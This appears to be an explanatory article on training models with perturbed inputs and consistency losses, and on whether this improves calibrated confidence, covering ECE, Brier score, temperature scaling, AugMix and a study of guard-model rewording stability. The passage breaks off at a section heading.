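# Consistency training and adversarial data augmentation for calibrated confidence

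## Confidence, calibration and training on perturbed inputs

Consistency training and adversarial data augmentation train a machine-learning model on altered copies of its inputs. These alterations, called perturbations, should leave the correct answer unchanged, as when someone rewords a film review or mistypes a letter in a news item. Adversarial data augmentation expands the training data with perturbed inputs that are hard for the model, though some papers use the name for random edits. Consistency training penalizes the model for giving different outputs for an input and its perturbed version. Researchers developed these methods mainly to raise accuracy or to make models harder to fool, but some also hope they will improve models' confidence estimates.

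Confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is right. The number can come from the model's output scores or, with a language model, from its text ("I am 85% sure"). Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

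$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A person using a model's answer must decide whether to act on it immediately or check it first. If a check carries a loss of 1 unit, acting on a wrong answer carries a loss of 10, and the answer is right with probability $p$, then acting without checking has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$. Checking is therefore better whenever $p$ is below 0.9. If the model reports a confidence of 0.95 for answers that are right only 80% of the time, the user expects a loss of 0.5, skips the check, and loses 2 on average. Automated systems face the same problem when they use confidence to decide whether to hand off work. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis system that should pass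 low-confidence cases to a doctor.

### Measuring it

Nobody can observe the true chance that a single answer is right, so the usual measures pool many answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

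$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. It gives the other 40 confidence 0.6, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. The model is overconfident on the 60 and slightly underconfident on the 40, but the errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. Comparing average confidence (0.78) with overall accuracy (0.74) would give a gap of only 0.04.

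ECE does not measure whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that got 74 of 100 answers right and gave each a confidence of 0.74 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help identify which answers to check. Most studies therefore report at least one other metric.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

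$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The score improves with better calibration and with better separation of the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so a change in the score can have either cause.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of confidence measures only the separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, which makes 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and ties in 940, so the AUROC is $(672 + 470)/1924$, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for confidence assigned at random.

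AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged but can change ECE substantially. The table shows different confidences for the same 100 answers.

| Confidence on the 60 and on the 40 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (as given) | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.59 |
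| 0.74 on all | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |

A method can improve calibration without making the model's confidence any better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The reverse also happens, so an improved AUROC alone does not show that calibration has improved.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair works by just such a rescaling, after training has ended. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each of its $K$ possible answers, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ first:

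$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 0.67 at temperature $T = 1$, 0.51 at $T = 2$ and 0.87 at $T = 0.5$. The top answer stays on top at every temperature, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no linear rescaling of the logits other than temperature scaling preserves every predicted answer.

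To fit $T$, one takes labelled data held out from training and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average log-loss, $-\log p$ of the correct answer. Mattei and Loureiro show that at this temperature, the loss on the held-out answers equals the loss one would expect if the model's probabilities were true. The search is easy and has a single solution as long as the model gets at least one held-out answer wrong. If it gets them all right, perhaps only because the set is small, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and confidence towards 1. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this.

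Temperature scaling is crude but works well. Guo and colleagues used it on a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. On a set of newsgroup texts, it fell from 8.02% to 4.11%. They traced the original overconfidence to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, higher confidence still lowers the training loss, so confidence keeps rising. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log-loss got worse. Mattei and Loureiro regard the causes as less settled than this 2017 account suggests, because later theoretical work found that calibration does not simply decline as networks grow.

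The fitted temperature is also specific to the kind of data used to fit it. Guo and colleagues assumed that training, held-out and test data share one distribution. When the distributions differ (a distribution shift), both accuracy and calibration get worse, according to a 2019 comparison summarised in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for one input. With two classes it also preserves the order of confidence between inputs, but with three or more it can change that order. Take one input with class probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At $T = 0.5$ their confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second input now ranks higher. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reports large and consistent AUROC gains from temperature scaling, along with occasional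 harm to ECE. Across 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found that the models whose AUROC gained tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, as in the example. But on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling lowered ECE and did not improve the choice of which answers to withhold. It is safest to treat temperature scaling as a correction to the level of confidence and to measure the ranking separately.

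Users of language models know temperature as a setting that makes the text more or less random. The arithmetic is the same as in temperature scaling, but users choose the temperature by taste instead of fitting it to labelled answers.

### Random edits, paraphrases and adversarial examples

Temperature scaling leaves the model's weights alone. Training on perturbed inputs changes them, and much depends on which perturbations one uses.

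Random edits take the least work to produce. In *EDA*, Wei and Zou (2019) edit text in four ways: they replace some words with synonyms, insert a synonym at a random place, swap two words, or delete words at random. Deletion turns "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" into "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life". Changing about a tenth of the words worked best for their small text classifiers. Heavy deletion badly hurt accuracy, probably because little of a sentence's meaning remains when half its words are gone. To test whether the edits preserved the correct label, they ran edited sentences through a trained network and found that its internal representations of them were close to those of the originals. This is fairly weak evidence, since a network can represent two sentences similarly even when a human reader would label them differently.

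In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) paraphrased whole sentences by back-translation, translating them into French and back. Random sampling during translation gave several versions of each sentence. One version of "Given the low budget and production limitations, this movie is very good" ended "the ouest film is very beautiful", with a stray French word, and another ended "the film was cheerful". Both versions are still positive, which is enough for a sentiment classifier. But "cheerful" would be a different answer if the task were to identify exactly what the reviewer thought of the film.

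Adversarial examples are found by searching for the change that most harms the model's prediction. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that processes news stories character by character. The classifier correctly labelled a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" near the end of the story changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

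The search follows the gradient, that is, the rate at which the model's loss $J$ changes as each part of the input changes. Let $x_{ij}^{(a)}$ stand for the presence of letter $a$ at position $j$ of word $i$. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

and the attack picks the position and letter for which this difference is largest. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to score every possible single-letter swap, and repeating the search builds up longer attacks. Allowed to alter up to a tenth of the characters, the attack produced wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence on more than 90% of the items it tried. People barely noticed. The median accuracy of human readers was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones. Whole words were a different matter, because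 swapping "good" for "bad" changes the correct answer. Once Ebrahimi and colleagues required the replacement to be close in meaning and of the same part of speech, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

### Virtual adversarial training

Two methods from 2017 to 2020 show how consistency training works. They were tested on image and text classifiers that are small by today's standards, but later methods keep the same basic loss.

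Training on random noise can leave a model exposed to a small change in one particular direction. Adversarial training addresses this by minimising the loss on the worst nearby input, but it needs the correct label to find that input. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the model's own current output as a "virtual" label.

1. Compute the model's output distribution $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$ for an input $x$, where $\hat\theta$ stands for the current weights, and hold it fixed.
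2. Find the small perturbation $r$, no longer than a chosen limit $\epsilon$, that moves the output furthest from this distribution:
$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \underset{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; D\bigl[p(y \mid x, \hat\theta),\; p(y \mid x + r, \hat\theta)\bigr]$$
3. Compute the distance $D$ between the fixed output and the output for $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$. This is the consistency loss for $x$.
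4. Adjust the weights to lower the average consistency loss, times a weight $\alpha$, plus the ordinary loss on the labelled examples.

For $D$ they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[p, q] = \sum_{y} p(y) \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the original input and 0.6 and 0.4 on the perturbed input, the divergence is 0.092 with natural logarithms. Swapping the arguments gives 0.105, so their order matters. The output on the original input comes first and is held fixed, and training moves the output on the perturbed input towards it.

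The search in step 2 cannot use the gradient at $r = 0$, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient of the divergence there, and scale the result to length $\epsilon$. This approximates the direction in which the divergence curves upward most steeply. Repeating the procedure would refine the estimate, but it brought no substantial gain. Training takes at most about three times as much computation as usual.

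The perturbation is a list of small numbers added to the input. This works for images but not for letters and words, so the text version adds the numbers to the vectors the network uses to represent words. The result does not correspond to any readable sentence.

With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and the rest unlabelled, searching for the worst direction gave an error rate of 14.87%, against 18.56% for the same method with random directions. Miyato and colleagues reduced the error further by adding a term that penalizes outputs spread over many classes. That term pushes confidence up on every input, including those the model gets wrong.

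### Unsupervised Data Augmentation

Xie and colleagues kept this scheme and changed the perturbation. In place of a calculated nudge they used realistic alterations: back-translated text, or images put through randomly chosen operations from a standard image library. Each training step takes one batch of labelled examples and a larger batch of unlabelled ones. The model computes an output for each unlabelled input $x_2$ and for its altered version $\hat{x}$, and the full loss is

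$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x_1)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x_2,\hat{x}}\bigl[\text{CE}\bigl(p_{\tilde\theta}(y \mid x_2),\; p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct label of a labelled example $x_1$, and $\tilde\theta$ is a frozen copy of the current weights, so the gradient flows only through the output on the altered input, as in virtual adversarial training. CE is the cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant when its first argument is frozen, so the two losses have the same gradient. The coefficient $\lambda$ was 1 in most experiments.

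Xie and colleagues explain why unlabelled inputs help by treating all inputs as points and linking any two that an alteration can turn into each other. If alterations never change the correct label, one labelled example determines the label of every point connected to it, directly or through a chain of links. Better alterations make more links, so fewer labels suffice. The argument depends entirely on alterations preserving the correct label. An alteration that changes it links two points that should be separate, and training on the loss then pushes the model to treat them alike.

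The kind of perturbation mattered in practice. On Yelp reviews with five star ratings and 2,500 labelled examples, the error was 50.80% without augmentation, 43.38% with random word replacement and 41.35% with back-translation. The main result was an error of 4.20% on IMDb film reviews with only 20 labels, slightly better than an earlier record of 4.32% with 25,000. Much of this accuracy came from starting with a version of the language model BERT already adapted to unlabelled film reviews, which reached 6.50% error with the same 20 labels and no consistency loss. The method only reduced the error to 25.23% when it started from random weights.

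"Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training" adds two techniques that directly affect confidence. Filtering drops an unlabelled image from the consistency loss unless the model's top probability on it exceeds a threshold (0.8 on CIFAR-10). Sharpening computes the frozen output at a temperature of 0.4, so the target is more confident than the model's original prediction. Both improved accuracy, but they can harm calibration because they train the model to be more confident in its existing predictions.

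### The common template

Set side by side, these methods are special cases of one loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{consistency}} + \mu\, L_{\text{calibration}}$$

The task loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers on labelled data. The consistency loss compares the output on an input with the output on its perturbed version. The calibration loss compares confidence with correctness, for example through the Brier score. Some methods, such as LM-TOAST for language models, train on this comparison as a separate task. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the consistency and calibration losses count. Virtual adversarial training and Unsupervised Data Augmentation both have $\mu = 0$. Plain data augmentation sets both weights to 0 and feeds perturbed inputs, with their labels, into the task loss. Temperature scaling is applied after training, so it is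 not in the formula and can be added to any of these methods.

The consistency loss needs no labels, which makes it very practical because unlabelled text and images are plentiful. But without labels, it does not measure correctness. Suppose a model classifies both a review and its paraphrase as positive with confidence 0.95. The consistency loss is zero whether the review is actually positive or negative, while a calibration loss based on the Brier score would be 0.0025 if it is positive and 0.9025 if it is negative. A model that ignored its input and always returned 0.95 for "positive" would be perfectly consistent, and only the other two parts of the loss would penalize it.

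## The case that stable confidence becomes better calibrated

If a model has 60% confidence in its answer under one wording of a question and 90% under another with the same meaning, at least one of those confidence levels must be wrong. The most hopeful view of consistency training is that removing such differences makes confidence more accurate without anyone supplying correct answers.

### The arithmetic

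Suppose a yes-or-no question has $n$ rewordings with the same correct label $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model gives "yes" a probability of $p_i$ on rewording $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these scores. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y)^2 = (\bar{p} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the average Brier score over the rewordings. The right side is the squared error of the average score plus the variance of the scores. We can prove the two sides are equal by splitting each error $p_i - y$ into $(p_i - \bar{p}) + (\bar{p} - y)$, squaring it, and averaging over the rewordings. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the average sum to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) has the same proof for weighted averages.

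If five rewordings have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the correct label is 1, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which gives an average Brier score of 0.11. The average of the five scores is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09, and their variance is 0.02. If training moved all five scores to 0.7, the average Brier score would fall from 0.11 to 0.09. If the correct label were 0, it would fall from 0.51 to 0.49. The gain equals the variance in both cases, so consistency training can achieve it without labels.

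*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits the identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. For ensembles, the identity is an argument for disagreement, because for a given average error of the members, the more they disagree, the better their average. With paraphrases, disagreement is a loss, because a user who types one wording gets the score for that wording rather than the average. Running the model on several rewordings and averaging the scores would recover this loss exactly, but would take several times the compute.

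The variance is also the most one can gain by settling on the average. The exact equation holds only for squared error and a plain average, but similar results exist for other losses. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with a logarithmic score. It combines language models' forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, and mixing them gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a fine-tuned model whose forecasts differed more from theirs gained about 2.7 points. By the same reasoning, a model whose confidence barely changes when a question is reworded has little to gain from consistency training.

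In the case most favourable to this view, the whole gain in the Brier score comes from better calibration. Suppose a model answers "yes" to five rewordings of each of many questions, with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions, regardless of wording, then the answers at each confidence level are right 70% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.12. Moving every score to 0.7 reduces the ECE to zero.

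A gain of this kind may also leave the ECE unchanged. If "yes" were correct for only 50% of those questions, no score would be too low, so the ECE would stay at 0.2. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap, would fall from 0.245 to 0.2.

The argument holds only if the rewordings share a correct label and training leaves the average score unchanged. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when inputs treated as equivalent have different labels. It studies networks designed to give exactly the same output for an input and its transformed versions, the limit that consistency training approaches. For instance, a classifier that ignores half-turns must give a handwritten 6 and a 9 the same answer. Earlier work showed that such a classifier's error rate cannot fall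 below the share of inputs whose label differs from the majority label in their group of equivalent inputs. The paper extends this result to bounds on calibration error, and in its experiments a mismatch between the network's symmetry and the data could make calibration worse.

### Consistency training on guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports the most direct recent test. It studies guard models, which check a language model's responses for harmful content by giving each one a probability of being safe. A score of at least 0.5 counts as "safe". One model gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations."

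The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote and reworded the responses. The same model then judged which rewordings kept the meaning. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted were rated close in meaning. Keeping only judgments with a probability of at least 0.95 raised this to 83%, but the model then found just 14.5% of the true matches. Some sets of "paraphrases" therefore probably mix different meanings. One test example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction.

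Training pulled the scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in each set towards a shared target $\hat{p}$, using the average absolute difference, or L1 loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}|$$

There was no task loss or calibration loss, so the training used no safety labels. Pinneri and Louizos compared three ways of setting the target:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Median:** the middle score.
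- **Skew-aware:** a percentile that depends on the shape of the distribution. They convert the scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and use the quartiles to see which side has the longer tail. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is low, for example the 25th percentile. If a few are unusually low, it is high, for example the 75th. For a roughly symmetric set it sits slightly below the middle, for example at the 40th percentile.

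An invented set of scores (0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90) shows the difference. The table gives the average Brier score if every score moved exactly to the target.

| Target | Value | Brier score if the response is safe | Brier score if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | – | 0.373 | 0.273 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.303 | 0.203 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Skew-aware | 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.063 |

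Only the mean target improves the score whatever the correct label is. The other two targets do better if the response is unsafe and worse if it is safe. The identity therefore favours the mean target, but the experimental results contradict this.

### Stability and accuracy

Pinneri and Louizos trained six models, a small and a large version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They measured stability by the label-flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one rewording moved the score across the 0.5 cutoff. Before training, rewording flipped on average 52% of the responses a model had scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), 56% of those in the middle and 0.5% of those scored as confidently safe (0.75 or more). After training with the skew-aware target, the rates were 8%, 36% and 0.5%.

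These groups make the method look somewhat better than it is, because training also moves responses from one group to another. With a single split at 0.5, the average flip rate fell from 68% to 45% among responses scored unsafe but rose from 1.6% to 2.6% among those scored safe, where it increased in five of the six models. Results were also mixed on styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell in all six models, but flips among confidently safe ones rose in three.

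The mean target often produced the fewest flips. In the middle group the rate was 14% for the larger models and 3% for the smaller ones, against 29% and 32% with the skew-aware target. But it made the models less accurate on BeaverTails, a test set with human safety labels. Relative to the original models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Target | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.71% | −1.29% |
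| Median | −0.60% | −1.46% |
| Skew-aware | +2.75% | +2.36% |

The skew-aware gains average about 1.6 percentage points. According to Pinneri and Louizos, the mean target pushed safety scores upwards and left some models with no confidently unsafe responses. A model that calls everything safe rarely flips. The scores moved closer together, but their average also moved, which is the failure the arithmetic shows is possible. In theory, a mean target fixes the average within one set, but all sets share the same weights, and this loss had no labelled examples to hold the scores in place.

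### What happened to calibration

Pinneri and Louizos report the following ECE on BeaverTails:

| Model | Before training | Mean | Median | Skew-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.2829 | 0.2616 | 0.2854 | 0.1852 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2555 | 0.2293 | 0.2488 | 0.1832 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.0467 | 0.1366 | 0.1200 | 0.0889 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.0866 | 0.1007 | 0.1031 | 0.1266 |
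| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.4830 | 0.4437 | 0.4758 | 0.4232 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.4832 | 0.4643 | 0.4893 | 0.4444 |
| Average | 0.2730 | 0.2727 | 0.2871 | 0.2419 |

Average ECE fell by about 11% with the skew-aware target. The largest reductions were 35% and 28%, for the two Llama Guard models, although the figure in the abstract is "up to 40%". Both Granite models were well calibrated at the start and got worse. Pinneri and Louizos write that training maintained their calibration, but the smaller model's ECE nearly doubled.

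The mean and median results count against the view that stability itself improves calibration. The mean target often made the models most stable but left average ECE unchanged, and the median target raised it. Average ECE fell only with a target that deliberately shifts the scores.

Pinneri and Louizos also compared their training with temperature scaling, which they applied to the original models and to the ones they had trained with the skew-aware target. These ECE values come from a separate table, which differs slightly from the previous one:

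| Model | Original | Original, scaled | Trained | Trained, scaled | Fitted temperatures (original, trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.2868 | 0.1809 | 0.1857 | 0.1198 | 5.00, 2.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2555 | 0.1742 | 0.1815 | 0.1182 | 5.00, 3.22 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.0470 | 0.0559 | 0.0902 | 0.0732 | 1.13, 0.75 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.0867 | 0.0866 | 0.1299 | 0.0451 | 0.96, 0.57 |
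| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.4843 | 0.3215 | 0.4282 | 0.2195 | 5.00, 5.00 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.4835 | 0.3846 | 0.4441 | 0.2367 | 5.00, 5.00 |

Temperature scaling, which used labelled data, beat consistency training on all six models when each was applied on its own, though only narrowly for Llama Guard. Combining the two gave the lowest ECE on five of the six models, which is the study's best evidence that consistency training improves calibration in a way that a single temperature cannot.

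That evidence is weaker than it looks, because six of the twelve fitted temperatures are exactly 5.0. Pinneri and Louizos call this "the maximum temperature", so the search probably hit a cap. The original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models all reached it, and a higher temperature might have reduced their ECE further. Only the Granite comparisons avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. Training plus scaling roughly halved the ECE of the 8B model, from 0.0866 to 0.0451, but for the 2B model it was worse than scaling alone.

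The fitted temperatures may also explain why training helped some models and hurt others. They fell for both Llama Guard models and both Granite models. For Granite they ended well below 1, so the trained models were underconfident. If training lowers confidence generally, it will improve calibration in an overconfident model and worsen it in one that was already roughly calibrated. That would fit the ECE results without any special link between stability and calibration.

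The ShieldGemma results deserve little weight. Its accuracy on a two-choice task was between 47% and 50% both before and after training. Assigning every response a confidence of 0.5 would lower its ECE to about 0.02 or less without giving the user any information, so a reduction from 0.48 to 0.22 is not evidence that its confidence is useful.

Pinneri and Louizos describe calibration and consistency as affecting each other, citing in part that temperature scaling also reduced some flip rates. For ShieldGemma 2B, the rate in the middle group fell from 51% to 3%. But temperature scaling only moves responses between the groups and never changes a predicted label. With a single split at 0.5, the flip rates were identical before and after scaling. They make the same point in their appendix.

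### AugMix

The hope that consistency training would improve calibration is older than guard models and first found support in image classification. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted classifiers that stay accurate and calibrated when image quality drops in ways that the training data did not include. Their method makes varied copies of an image without distorting it beyond recognition:

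1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply each chain to the original.
2. Blend the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. Blend the outcome with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered copy.

The model then produces an output for the original and for each altered copy. Call these $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $M$ be their average. The consistency loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three outputs from $M$:

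$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\bigl(D_{\text{KL}}[p_0, M] + D_{\text{KL}}[p_1, M] + D_{\text{KL}}[p_2, M]\bigr)$$

This loss has the same form as the variance term in the Brier identity, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. With two classes, if the three outputs assign one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then $M$ assigns it 0.8 and the loss is about 0.022. Unlike the guard-model training, AugMix keeps the ordinary loss on labelled originals, which helps keep the average from drifting.

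Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. They trained without operations that overlap with these corruptions. The figures below are averages over four networks.

| | Standard training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| RMS calibration error on clean images | 5.7% | 3.6% |
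| Error on corrupted images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| RMS calibration error on corrupted images | 23.0% | 8.5% |

Predictions also became more stable. When an image changed gradually, as in a video that slowly brightens, the chance that the predicted class changed between adjacent frames fell from 4.3% to 1.6%, and all four networks improved. On ImageNet, AugMix cut clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Calibration error stayed fairly level as the corruptions grew more severe, even though classification error increased.

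Much of the calibration gain on corrupted images could come from higher accuracy. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right at the same confidence, and the error rate fell by 16.5 points. The results on clean images are more informative, because calibration error fell by about a third while accuracy hardly changed. But one of the four networks, ResNeXt, had the same calibration error, 3.0%, with both methods.

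It is also unclear how much of the calibration gain came from the consistency loss, because when Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, they reported only the effect on error. For one network, error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 26.9% with standard training, 13.1% with the blended images alone and 11.2% with the consistency loss added, so most of the accuracy gain came from the images.

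### Consistency training on Gaussian noise

A later study did separate the two for calibration. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) replaced the blended images with random noise. For each training image $x$, the method draws a noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and a maximum $\sigma_{\max}$, adds normally distributed noise $\delta$ of that strength to every pixel, and penalizes the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[p(x), p(x+\delta)]$ in addition to the ordinary loss on the clean image.

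When the noise is weak, the average penalty is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\sum_k p_k(x)\,\bigl\|\nabla_x \log p_k(x)\bigr\|^2$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ and the gradient measures how fast its logarithm changes as the pixels change. Lowering the penalty thus makes the output flatter around each training image, so that small changes have less effect. This explains why the method makes confidence stable, but only experiments can show whether calibration improves too.

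Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis compared their method with standard training and with ordinary training on noisy images. The next table shows their results for a small network, ResNet-18. The noisy test images contained different kinds of noise from the Gaussian noise used in training.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Accuracy under noise | ECE under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
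| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.3% | 3.3% | 60.3% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.9% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise consistency | 93.6% | 3.1% | 90.9% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 75.8% | 7.0% | 30.6% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy images | 67.8% | 10.3% | 65.5% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100, noise consistency | 72.8% | 5.4% | 68.4% | 7.8% |

Training on noisy images accounts for most of the improvement under noise, as in AugMix. But it made calibration worse on clean images, while noise consistency made it better than with standard training. On CIFAR-100, noise consistency did this even though its clean accuracy was three points lower than with standard training, so higher accuracy cannot explain the better calibration. Among the image results, this is the strongest support for the view that stable confidence becomes better calibrated.

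The comparison does not fully isolate the consistency loss. The version without it applied the task loss only to noisy images, while the full method applied the task loss to clean ones, which may account for some of the difference on clean images. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also used clean test accuracy to choose which version of each trained model to report, which can make results look slightly better than they would on new data.

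Noise consistency and AugMix can be combined by adding both losses. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, RMS calibration error across all corruptions was 20.1% with standard training, 9.8% with AugMix, 10.1% with noise consistency and 2.7% with both. But the benefit depended on the network. With DenseNet-121 on the same data, adding noise consistency to AugMix raised calibration error from 2.7% to 5.5% on corrupted images and from 4.6% to 9.4% on clean ones, although it improved accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, noise consistency alone changed calibration error little, from 6.4% to 6.9% on clean images and from 39.1% to 37.8% on corrupted ones.

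## The case for training confidence as a task of its own

A consistency loss rewards a model for giving the same confidence to a question and its rewording, whether or not the answer is right. Some researchers conclude that a model has to learn separately which of its answers are right, from graded examples of its own successes and failures. Perturbed inputs then have the smaller role of providing more examples of mistakes, which are scarce because good models make few on familiar data.

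The case rests on a simple property of the usual training loss. Suppose a model cannot tell the answers in some group apart, a share $q$ of them are right, and the model gives them all confidence $p$. If it trains on predicting whether each answer is right, its average log-loss on the group is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero only at $p=q$, so the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

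The argument covers only data like the training data, and the first experiments soon ran into that limit.

### Two studies from 2022

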